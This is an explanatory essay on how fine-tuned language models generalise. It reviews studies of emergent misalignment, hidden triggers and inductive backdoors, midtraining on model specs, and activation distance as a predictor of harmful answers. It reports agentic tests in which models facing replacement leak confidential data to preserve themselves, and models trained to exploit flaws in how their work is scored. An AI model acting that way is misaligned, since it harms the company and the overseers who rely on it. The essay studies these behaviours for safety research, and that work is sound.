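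A critic doubted this explanation, arguing that language models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical, which would hardly lead them to praise dictators. The reply was that some questions are borderline. Jaw pain, for example, might be a medical or a dental problem. A model that is only 95% sure which rule applies has to hedge, whereas a model that has learned the general solution never does. If this is right, a narrow model should be less confident in its bad advice when a question is less clearly medical, and marking every medical question with an unmistakable tag should shrink the gap in loss.

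If the misfire account is right, training would favour the general solution because it has no condition to get wrong and therefore fits the data better. Complexity would then matter only to the extent that it makes a policy harder to learn accurately, and a complicated policy with a reliable condition would have no disadvantage.

Neither study separates the effect of complexity from the effect of fit. In the S4 experiment, networks with a lower local learning coefficient also had a lower training loss, and in the medical experiment the solution with the smaller norm also had the lower loss. Selection for lower loss alone could therefore explain both results. Testing whether complexity has a separate effect would require comparing solutions that differ in complexity but have the same training loss.

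### How general the general solution is

The choice between narrow and general is also less clear-cut than the choice between two tables. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built an artificial language in which every task has two equally coherent kinds of answer, such as the last step of a sequence or the first. They trained a small language model on this language, fine-tuned it to give the first kind of answer everywhere, and then fine-tuned it to give the second kind for one task in one domain (the equivalent of a subject such as medicine).

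The second kind of answer spread much more to the same task in other domains than to other tasks, even in similar domains, so the outcome lies between the narrow solution and the fully general one. Neither kind of answer is harmful, so a concept of evil learned in pretraining cannot explain this pattern. Askin and colleagues found the same tendency in ordinary language, where models fine-tuned on harmful tutoring were especially harmful when tutoring in other subjects.

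Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same internal direction, which suggests a single general solution. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In one model, the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more harmful. There may be several general solutions, and which one a model learns may depend on the form of the data as well as its subject.

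Superficial features can also distort measurements of how durable a fix is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in response length accounted for much of why a few good examples seemed to remove emergent misalignment almost immediately. When response lengths were matched, models could switch repeatedly between harmful and good behaviour.

### Adding examples from other subjects

The most obvious way to rule out the general solution is to include good answers on other subjects. Soligo's team tried this first, with poor results, before turning to the KL penalty. Models still became generally harmful when only a sixth of the examples were bad medical advice and the rest were good advice on other subjects. Eliminating general harm took about twelve good examples for each bad one, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

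Kaczér and colleagues had much more success with far fewer examples. They added about 270 ordinary helpful answers, equal to 5% of the harmful data. In the smaller model trained on medical data, randomly chosen examples reduced the rate of harmful answers to general questions from 19.8% to 4.4%. Examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did reduced it to 1.5%. The rate of bad medical advice stayed at about 52% in both cases. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the two teams used different models and different kinds of good examples, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

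A model that rarely gives harmful answers to general questions has not necessarily learned the narrow solution. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned models on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the standard general questions. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful. The model had learned a third completion, between poisoning only fish recipes and being harmful everywhere, in which a mention of fish or the sea could lead to harm unrelated to cooking.

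## How pretraining on natural language changes the choice

A researcher can check all 14,400 entries in the multiplication table of a group of 120 elements, but can't check every prompt in natural language. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words. Nearly all are nonsense, but if just ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10²⁰ prompts of that length. Almost any prompt of more than a sentence or so is therefore new to the model. An answer may also be any text, so experimenters can't list every completion and instead test for the few they have thought of.

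Measures of divergence also become less useful. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model only on requests to name a bird. Questions about US states, requests for poems and questions about medicine all have zero probability in the fine-tuning data. If the deployment distribution consists of any one of these, total variation is 1 and the largest density ratio is infinite, so we can't use either measure to rank them. If the training distribution includes pretraining, all three resemble text in the training data, but nobody can estimate how probable a particular prompt was among trillions of words. For language models, the divergence claim therefore has to specify which training distribution it refers to, as well as which measure.

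Pretraining also changes which concepts a model has when fine-tuning begins. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, cite evidence that fine-tuning draws on concepts the model already has instead of teaching new ones. A language model starts fine-tuning with representations of coins, verbs, honesty and the nineteenth century, whereas the CoinRun agents had no concept of a coin when their training began.

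### Complexity relative to a pretrained model

Pretraining changes the length of a description much as the choice of programming language does. Let M be the pretrained model, and let L(h | M) be the number of bits it takes to specify completion h to someone who already has M. The extra cost of the intended completion is then

K_M = L(intended | M) − L(proxy | M)

For the idealised Bayesian learner, K_M replaces K, the proxy's advantage in bits. More pretraining can shrink K_M or make it negative, even if the fine-tuning data stay the same.

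A rule that sorts sentences by whether the main verb ends in "-ing" might take thousands of bits to describe to a learner that knows no English, because the description has to include what a verb is and how to find the main one. If M already has a feature for this rule among 2¹⁵ features, a 15-bit label is enough. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?*, an essay on which values AI systems might end up with, tentatively suggests that values common in pretraining text may be easy to learn for the same reason.

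This measure can predict behaviour only if someone estimates it before fine-tuning. Inferring it from what the model learned would make it what Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity.

### Surface rules and grammatical rules

Researchers first studied how pretraining affects this choice in tasks about grammar. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 20 classification tasks, each pairing a linguistic feature with a surface feature. In one task, every training sentence labelled 1 had a main verb in the "-ing" form and contained the word "the", while every sentence labelled 0 had neither. The test sentences had only one of the two features.

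The team first checked that the models could learn each feature by itself. Most learned them almost perfectly even after little pretraining, although two of the four linguistic features required about 100 million words. But when a surface feature and a linguistic feature both fitted the data, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly chose the surface rule. Only the public version regularly chose the linguistic rule, and it still often chose the surface one.

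Having a feature is therefore not enough to make a model use it. A 15-bit label for every feature means that each takes the same number of bits to specify, but an efficient code would give shorter labels to features that M uses more often. Pretraining seems to keep changing how many bits each feature needs long after the feature has appeared.

The researchers also replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences with ones on which only the linguistic rule gave the right label.

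| Words of pretraining text | Distinguishing sentences at which the linguistic rule began to prevail |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 100, if at all |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | between 10 and 30 |
| about 30 billion | about 0 |

For the idealised learner, the two rules are equally likely when the distinguishing sentences together provide K_M bits of evidence against the surface rule, where K_M is the number of extra bits needed to describe the linguistic rule. If each sentence provided about the same amount of evidence in every model, K_M fell as the amount of pretraining text grew, and was almost zero by 30 billion words. The models pretrained on less text were generally smaller too, so the amount of text was not the only difference between them.

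The models relied on some surface rules much more than others. Most ignored sentence length and followed the linguistic rule even when no training sentences distinguished the two, but they relied heavily on whether a sentence was in title case. Both surface rules can be stated briefly in English, so the length of their descriptions does little to predict this difference.

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) found that a feature's influence on such choices depends on the evidence for it in the fine-tuning data and on its *extractability*, meaning how easily it can be recovered from the pretrained model's representations. If a grammatical feature is as easy to extract as the presence of a word, the model may need little or no evidence to rely on the grammatical feature instead. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased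 Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to training by reward.

Researchers can measure extractability before fine-tuning, so it avoids the circularity of trivial simplicity. But Lovering and colleagues did not establish that extractability causes a model to use a feature, since something else about pretraining could make the feature both easier to extract and more likely to be used.

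### How stable the preference for grammar is

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) showed how data from one task can change the rule a network learns for another. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. Turning "The dog will sleep" into "Will the dog sleep?" fits both a surface rule (move the first auxiliary verb) and the grammatical rule (move the auxiliary of the main clause). The rules differ on "The dog that can bark will sleep", which the surface rule turns into "Can the dog that bark will sleep?" None of the training questions distinguished between the rules.

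The networks also practised copying statements unchanged. Networks from all 50 random seeds failed to learn the grammatical rule when none of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, like "that can bark", but the networks strongly favoured the rule when every copied statement had one. Copying a statement provides no evidence about how to form a question, but sentences with a clause in the middle are easier to predict with a tree-like analysis of grammar, and the network can reuse that analysis for questions. Pretraining could likewise make a completion easier to learn by giving the network an analysis it can reuse.

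When the data were mixed, with about a tenth of the copied statements lacking a middle clause, the outcome depended on chance. Some runs settled on the grammatical rule, some on the surface rule, and others kept switching between them during training. All of them correctly answered every question of the kind used in training.

More recent work with natural text has also had mixed results. The BabyLM challenge invites researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, closer to the amount a child hears. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), most entries still followed surface rules on Warstadt's tasks, though more text usually helped. One entry with a modified architecture scored well, sometimes better than the much larger Llama 2. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) found that using text closer to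 what children hear had only limited effects on grammatical performance.

Training on artificial symbols before any English can also help. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) first trained a billion-parameter model on formal languages, whose strings follow exact rules. The model then reached the same loss on English with a third less training text, and generalised better on grammar. The grammatical benefit may not carry over to other settings. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports one comparison in which models without this first stage scored 79.6% on a grammar test, and models first trained on interleaved brackets scored only 0.6 points lower.

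### Model Spec Midtraining

Some AI companies write a *model spec* or constitution, a document that describes how their models should behave, and then fine-tune the models on examples of that behaviour. The same examples may be consistent with several different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, added a *midtraining* stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained the model on synthetic documents, such as memos, reports and blog posts, that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

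Their main demonstration used preferences about cheese:

1. The researchers wrote two specs with the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explained them by a preference for affordable things, the other by a preference for things associated with America.
2. They midtrained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec.
3. They fine-tuned both copies on the same chat transcripts, which expressed the cheese preferences.
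4. They tested both copies on subjects that the transcripts did not cover.

The copy trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper and more accessible items in art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on documents about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. This pattern held on average over four training seeds. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese transcripts showed the values less strongly. The documents had to present the preferences as a consequence of the value. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that merely mentioning the two together was not enough.

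The researchers then tested whether midtraining improves the behaviour of agents. In these tests, a model handling a company's email learns that it may be replaced and can try to prevent this in harmful ways, such as leaking confidential data. The new spec discussed why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and the fine-tuning data were single-turn conversations with no tools. One of the researchers explained in a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* that these models, unlike the cheese models, had been through chat training before midtraining.

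| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining also reduced the fine-tuning data needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. However, fine-tuning alone on up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning also brought Qwen3-32B almost to zero, so enough demonstrations can produce much of the same effect as the documents.

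After training on a spec that contained only rules, Qwen2.5-32B misused the rules to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Explaining the values behind the rules reduced this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules of the same total length reduced it to 12%.

### Tests of midtraining

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They wanted to know whether the documents changed what the models learned from the cheese transcripts or simply made them more pro-American or more concerned with affordability whatever came next. Writing T for how strongly a model shows the value, they calculated

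T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose a model takes pro-American positions 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 50% with documents only, 42% with cheese only and 70% with both. Combining them then adds 70 − 42 − 50 + 40 = 18 points beyond the sum of their separate effects.

Testing two values in six models gave twelve results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginally so, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed an effect of 0.16 for America but none for affordability. These were single runs that only approximated the original method, because some of its data and scoring code were unavailable. Still, they suggest the cheese result is fragile.

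Baines and colleagues found a much stronger effect in an invented world where a model assigns trading crews to voyages. The model can follow either a profit rule, which minimises cost, or a charter, which applies three qualification tests and then up to four tie-breaks, none of them about price. Both rules gave the same answer in all 8,192 fine-tuning examples. On cases where they differed, a model midtrained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and one midtrained on documents about profit followed the profit rule 92% of the time.

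A few distinguishing examples undid this. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, the charter model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. Replacing 2% with examples that favoured the charter reduced the profit model's preference for profit from 92% to 46%. Even after midtraining on documents containing 190 million *tokens* (words or parts of words), the idealised learner would also switch if the charter made each contrary example very improbable. At 10 bits of evidence each, 164 examples would outweigh an advantage of up to 1,640 bits, so the switch doesn't show that midtraining has little force.

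In a replication of the agent tests, midtraining reduced but did not remove the effect of contrary examples. With 2% of the fine-tuning answers inverted, Qwen2.5-32B acted harmfully 31% of the time after midtraining and 65% of the time without it. With 20% inverted, the midtrained model's rate was 67%, about the same as the untreated model's.

Midtraining was also unreliable for rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. Another set of examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining on text about the other two raised compliance with them from 19% to 53% in one large model, but only from 26% to 37% in another. In an experiment with an invented version of Python, the largest model used four undemonstrated rules about 75% of the time after midtraining and chat training. This fell to about 50% after fine-tuning on 1,024 examples, mostly code demonstrating four other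 rules.

After the charter model switched to profit, it could still explain the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* similarly reports that early midtrained versions of Gemini 3 Flash could recall the traits they had read about but did not reliably act on them. Later versions improved on most safety tests. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of alignment midtraining tend to disappear after further training in reasoning.

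### The case against a fixed ranking

Any ranking of completions by simplicity that is fixed before pretraining ranks either the charter or the profit rule as simpler. Both models fitted the same fine-tuning examples, so the complexity claim predicts that both would learn the simpler rule. They learned different rules, so the ranking is wrong about one of the models, whatever measure of complexity it uses. It is more likely wrong about the charter model, because "Choose the cheapest" is plausibly much shorter than the charter. The cheese experiment is weaker evidence for the same argument because its replications were inconsistent.

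A defender can reply that the documents were training data too. The two models had then seen different data, and each may have learned the simplest completion that fitted all of it. For the idealised learner, this amounts to measuring complexity relative to the midtrained model. If D_doc(h) is the data cost of the documents under completion h, its preferences at the start of fine-tuning correspond to

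L(h | M) = L(h) + D_doc(h) + a constant

The reply is coherent, but it changes the claim. Complexity relative to M now depends on the evidence in all the pretraining data, so a completion that is long by any ordinary measure can count as simple if that evidence favours it.

Earlier training can also affect how a behaviour generalises without providing evidence about that behaviour. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers first trained a model playing a character to respond to 8,000 pieces of ordinary web text as it would by default. They then trained it, in the same character, to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. A measure of how far this behaviour stayed confined to the character was 34.6 points without the first stage and 2.0 with it. The behaviour spread because the first stage had brought the character closer to the model's default, even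 though the web text had no special connection with the behaviour.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) shows that midtraining can also suppress the generalisation of one property of the fine-tuning examples while another still generalises. The researchers fine-tuned models on risky advice written in distinctive styles, such as German or Shakespearean English, and marked the advice with a tag the models had learned about in midtraining. The models still used these styles on untagged prompts, but midtraining suppressed the spread of harmful behaviour.

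What a model learns from data may even depend on details of its parameters that nobody could infer from the text. Alex Cloud and colleagues, whose study Nature Asia (2026) summarises, prompted GPT-4.1 to prefer owls and trained another model on its output. The second model acquired the preference, though the data contained no reference to it. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga*, the effect did not appear when the two models had different base models. A ranking of relative complexity that works for one model may therefore fail for another, so the measure has to be specific to the model being fine-tuned.

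### Outdated bird names

Models can also generalise in ways that nobody intended. Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the user asked for a bird species and the assistant gave a name used in the nineteenth century but not today. The model then often answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, it said that the United States had 38 states and cited the telegraph as a major recent invention.

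The researchers explain this by comparing three assistants the model could learn to imitate. A modern assistant fits the training data badly, because it would almost never give only outdated bird names. An assistant with a nineteenth-century outlook fits well, and so does one that has this outlook only when asked about birds. The bird condition would be easy to learn, because nearly all the training prompts just asked for a bird species. But the researchers suggest that the conditional assistant is still more complex for this model, because the model's pretraining text contains many nineteenth-century speakers and probably none who adopt that outlook only to name birds.

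For someone writing a program from scratch, using old names only for birds could well be the simpler behaviour, since a list of those names is far shorter than a description of how people wrote and thought in the nineteenth century. A model that already represents the period needs only a short label for it, and restricting the behaviour to birds makes the description longer. The same reasoning might explain why training on half the rules of the invented Python did not lead the model to follow the rest, since it had seen that language only in a limited set of synthetic documents.

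Betley and colleagues present this as an explanation after the fact, not as a way to predict what a new dataset will do. They had not measured the complexity of the two completions, but suggested comparing parameter norms, as Soligo's team did for narrow and general harm. A reader proposed another test: mixing in modern answers on other subjects. If the birds-only completion is more complex, the model should then need more bird examples to learn the old names equally well.

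Another of their experiments shows that even relative complexity can't fully explain how a model generalises. They trained models to act like particular US presidents when a prompt contained a code with the president's number hidden in a fixed position. Some random seeds led to perfect accuracy on presidents left out of training, while others stayed at chance, although training performance looked similar. All the seeds shared the same pretrained model and data, so a ranking based only on the model and data could not explain why some generalised and others didn't.

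It may be easier to predict how far a behaviour spreads than which completion a model will learn. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often fine-tuned models show an unsafe or flattering persona inside and outside the training subject. After a transformation that stretches rates near 0% and 100%, the two rates lay close to a straight line in most tests. A line fitted to other models predicted a new model's rates well for flattery (a median R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect) and less well for unsafe behaviour (0.67). This method needs no measure of complexity, but researchers must know in advance which behaviour to look for.

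### Reward models that favour internet text

Older experiments show that pretraining can make a proxy goal easy for a model to learn. In 2023, Clymer and colleagues studied *reward models*, which judge which of two responses is better, across 69 shifts between training and test data. In one of the more extreme changes of subject, a model based on LLaMA-30B and fine-tuned to judge Python programming answers was right on 84% of questions about US history, where guessing would give 50%.

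In other shifts, the response that followed the instruction was not the one that most resembled ordinary human text. In one simplified example, the model must name an animal that barks without answering in capitals, although the prompt includes an offer of $100 for using them. Reward models often failed on prompts like this by scoring the response of someone who wanted the money above the one that followed the instruction. Adding an offer of money changes the text less than moving from Python to history does, but it harmed generalisation more. This is further evidence against the divergence claim if divergence is measured by how different the prompts look.

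Clymer and colleagues found that reward models typically prefer responses with low *perplexity*, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. In ordinary datasets the better response is often the more predictable one, so this preference can produce high scores even after an extreme change of subject. It fails when following the instruction requires an unusual answer. The researchers attribute some of the successes and some of the failures to this preference, which was already available from pretraining on internet text before fine-tuning began.

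The researchers also fine-tuned the models on up to 650 examples like those in the test, to check whether they were incapable of the harder judgements, and used the resulting accuracy as an estimate of what the models could do. They also tried several methods for drawing out the concept of instruction-following without such examples. Some of these methods did better than standard fine-tuning on the 15 hardest shifts, but they still scored near or below chance on six of those shifts.

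## Distance inside a language model as a predictor

How different two prompts look to a reader is a poor guide to how a model will generalise. Clymer and colleagues' reward models generalised from Python prompts to history prompts but often failed when a prompt mentioned an offer of money. Total variation and the density ratio can't rank new prompts either. Researchers can instead compare the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute as it processes each prompt. *Representation distance* is how far apart the activations for two prompts are. Researchers can measure it before fine-tuning, so they can use it to test the divergence claim on language models.

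The main test comes from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, in which Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful examples from one subject and looked at where else the harm appeared. If the harmful behaviour fades with distance, as the divergence claim suggests, prompts far from the fine-tuning data should get safer answers than prompts close to it.

### How the distance is calculated

The calculation uses the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning:

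1. Run the model on the prompts in the fine-tuning data. For each prompt, record the activations of one middle layer at the last token, which is a list of thousands of numbers.
2. Average these lists to get the centre of the fine-tuning prompts, μ.
3. Run the model on a test prompt and record its activations a at the same layer and position.
4. Calculate the distance from the angle between a and μ:

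distance = 1 − cos(a, μ) = 1 − (a · μ) / (|a| |μ|)

Suppose each list had only two numbers and the centre was (4, 3). A prompt at (8, 6) points in the same direction, so its distance is 0. A prompt at (5, 0) has a distance of 0.2, and one at (3, −4), at right angles to the centre, has a distance of 1.

Li and colleagues drew 2,000 test prompts from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Many prompts, such as requests to translate a sentence, leave little room for a harmful answer. To remove these, the researchers told a small model to be evil and kept the 822 prompts on which its answers scored above 50 out of 100 for harm. They then tested 12 pairings of six models (14 to 32 billion parameters) with four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. GPT-5.4 scored the answers for harm.

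For each combination, the researchers sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into bins of at most 20 and averaged the harm scores in each bin. They then calculated a rank correlation, which is −1 if harm always falls as distance grows and 0 if there is no trend. The correlation was negative in all 12 combinations and averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. So even a model that has learned the general solution described by Soligo and colleagues is not equally harmful on all prompts.

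### Bins, layers and judges

The correlation of −0.73 is between averages, and distance is a much weaker guide to any single prompt. If harm falls in a straight line with distance and everything else is random noise, averaging 20 prompts cuts the variance of the noise to a twentieth, so a correlation of only −0.23 across individual prompts would become about −0.73 across bins. Distance would then account for about 5% of the variation in harm between individual prompts. The true share could be higher, because some of the scatter between bins may come from a curved trend instead of noise. Binned averages can help identify risky kinds of prompt, but they can't show that a particular prompt is safe.

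The researchers also reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each combination, which they could identify only after scoring the fine-tuned models. A forecaster has to choose the layer in advance, so reporting the strongest one exaggerates how well distance would work as a forecast. The effect is probably modest, because the correlation was negative across many layers.

The choice of distance measure matters more. When Li and colleagues used straight-line distance instead of the angle, the correlation changed sign for Gemma fine-tuned on insecure code, so that more distant prompts got more harmful answers. Gemma's activations at that layer all point in nearly the same direction but vary greatly in length, so straight-line distance mostly measured length. The definition of representation distance doesn't favour the angle, and someone who had chosen straight-line distance beforehand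 would have predicted wrongly for this model.

The harm scores were noisy too. The researchers scored 200 answers by hand, and the rank correlation between their scores and GPT-5.4's was 0.60. Two other language models agreed with GPT-5.4 about equally well. Random scoring errors would only weaken the link between distance and harm, but errors that depend on the kind of prompt could create a false one, for example if GPT-5.4 scored bad advice more harshly than equally bad code.

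### Prompts that leave more room for harm

Distance may also be a proxy for another property of the prompts, such as how open-ended they are. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate each prompt for open-endedness, with "write me a poem" near the top of the scale and a request for exact repetition at the bottom. For the three advice datasets, which account for eight of the 12 combinations, the prompts closest to the fine-tuning data also tended to be the most open-ended. Those prompts might get more harmful answers simply because they allow more kinds of answer. Insecure code showed no such strong link, so its four combinations are better evidence that distance itself is predictive.

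The researchers compared those four fine-tuned models with the original models, which they made harmful either by telling them to be evil or by showing them eight examples of harmful answers. This comparison used all 2,000 prompts. The table gives the rank correlation between distance from the insecure-code data and harm.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight harmful answers |
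|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does something different from giving a model an evil persona. The results from the first three models support this conclusion, but Olmo's do not. Olmo's correlation was as strong when it was only told to be evil and had never been trained on the insecure code. For Olmo, prompts near the code data may simply be ones that readily draw harmful answers, so the fine-tuning result is weak evidence that harm spread outwards from the data.

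### Changing the format of the fine-tuning data

If harm spreads to prompts that the model represents as similar, the form of the fine-tuning data should matter as well as its subject. Li and colleagues tested this by rewriting datasets in another format. In one dataset, the assistant expresses unpopular tastes. Asked about music, for example, it says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music, and the assistant writes code that returns the same sentence. Changing the format reduced misalignment in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average.

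Format also had a large effect on how the models changed internally. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers computed a *misalignment direction*, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless answers. In Qwen, training on bad medical advice and training on unpopular tastes produced directions with a cosine similarity of 0.80, although the subjects have little in common. The directions from bad medical advice and from the same advice rewritten as code had a similarity of only 0.46.

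These results fit the distance account but don't establish it. Rewriting changed the answers as well as the prompts, so the models may have learned less harmful behaviour from a sentence inside a function, however far the test prompts were from the training prompts.

### Small changes that keep a prompt's meaning

Distance failed as a predictor when the researchers changed a prompt's wording but kept its meaning. They took eight standard questions for detecting emergent misalignment and added one or a few random tokens to the end of each, in 200 different ways. In the four models they examined, a question's harm score varied by between 52 and 74 points on average, depending on the tokens added. They also tried 100 paraphrases.

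Distance hardly predicted which versions would be more harmful. Neither did the misalignment direction, at least not consistently. The researchers therefore fitted a new direction v for each combination of model and dataset, using the 822 Chatbot Arena prompts. If xᵢ is the original model's activations for prompt i and yᵢ is the harm score after fine-tuning, v is the direction that minimises

average of ((xᵢ − μ) · v − yᵢ)² + α |v|²

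The last term keeps v small to avoid overfitting those 822 prompts. The predicted harm for a new prompt is (x − μ) · v. In these tests, x and μ were averages over the response tokens, because the added tokens directly alter the activations at the end of the prompt.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Change to the prompt | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | random tokens | −0.06 | +0.34 | +0.53 |
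| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | paraphrase | −0.23 | +0.24 | +0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | random tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | paraphrase | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | random tokens | −0.12 | +0.69 | +0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | paraphrase | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.33 |

A good predictor would have a correlation close to −1 in the distance column and +1 in the other two. These correlations again use binned averages, so even the fitted direction leaves much of the variation unexplained.

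A single distance discards most of the information in the activations. Two prompts can lie equally far from the centre in different directions, and perhaps only some of those directions affect harm. The fitted direction keeps that information, but fitting it requires harm scores from the fine-tuned model. Developers can therefore use it to predict how a model will behave on new prompts only after someone has trained and tested the model.

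Zhang and colleagues had similar success with individual prompts, with the same drawback. They measured each prompt's activations along 150 random directions in the original model, then fitted a regression to predict how harmless or aligned the answers would be after fine-tuning. On prompts left out of the fit, the regression explained between about 20% and 50% of the variation. They report in their slides that its typical error was 3 to 7.5 points smaller, on a 100-point scale, than from guessing the average score every time. The regression did not use distance from the fine-tuning data, so some of what makes a prompt vulnerable may have little to do with how close it is to that data.

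They also found evidence for one step in the distance account. The more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the fine-tuning prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning changed both sets of activations. In a middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how similar the changes were, while overlap with random directions explained only 3%. In the last layer, overlap with the fine-tuning prompts explained only 26%. The experiment measured changes in activations, which do not necessarily lead to harmful answers.

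### Forecasts made before training

A stricter test is to choose the measure and make the prediction before looking at the behaviour. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained models on one value at a time, taken from Anthropic's constitution for its models, and measured how each model's support for 66 values changed. For example, a model that sided with a value in 40% of dilemmas before training and 70% afterwards would score 0.5, because it had closed half of the gap to 100%.

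To predict these scores, Liu and colleagues computed a direction for each value: the original model's average activations on answers that supported the value, minus its average on answers that opposed it. They then compared the directions for each pair of values. They chose the layer by how well its direction could steer the model on separate questions, without using the scores they wanted to predict.

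The best activation-based methods reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the actual effects, whereas comparing written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05. No similarity measure could have exceeded about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty. The 0.45 is lower than Li and colleagues' 0.73, but it covers individual pairs of values instead of bins of 20 prompts, and it is closer to a real forecast.

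*The Persona Hierarchy Model* measures a different distance, between the model's default character and the *system prompt* (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) used in training. Across 120 fine-tuned models, behaviour learned under a system prompt far from the default tended to stay confined to that prompt. Distance before training correlated with confinement afterwards at 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for another.

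In the same study's experiment with web text, the first stage of training cut a "playful" character's distance from the default from 0.022 to 0.001, and the confinement of the scoring exploits learned later fell from 18.5 points to about zero. Training the playful character to imitate three other characters instead cut the distance to between 0.010 and 0.014, and confinement to between 7 and 12 points. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that distance affects confinement, although the imitation training may have changed more than the distance, and the pattern was less regular for other behaviours. The researchers also caution that distance can be used to rank contexts but not to estimate how far a given behaviour will spread.

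Activations can also show similarities between prompts that are not obvious from their wording. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful advice while a system prompt told them to be malicious. The models were mostly harmless without that prompt, but some other prompts made them harmful again. The similarity between a prompt's activations and those of the training examples predicted which prompts would do this, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.77 in two models, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for text similarity. Kwon and colleagues measured the activations after fine-tuning and picked the layer with the best correlation, so this too is an explanation after the fact.

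### Distance in meaning and effects on later tasks

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) measures distance by subject matter instead of activations. It fine-tuned models on liberal or conservative conversations, then tested them with direct political questions, broader questions about their worldview, and a separate gender-bias task. The ideological shift became smaller as the questions moved further from politics, as the divergence claim predicts. But the training still affected behaviour on the gender-bias task, so a smaller shift in stated opinions did not mean that later tasks were unaffected.

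The same researchers also trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This changed the models' attitudes on closely related questions but not on loosely related ones, and the facts learned from the documents did not affect what the models did in later tasks. Opinions expressed in conversation did carry over to what the model did, so how far an effect reaches depends on the form of the training data as well as on distance in meaning.

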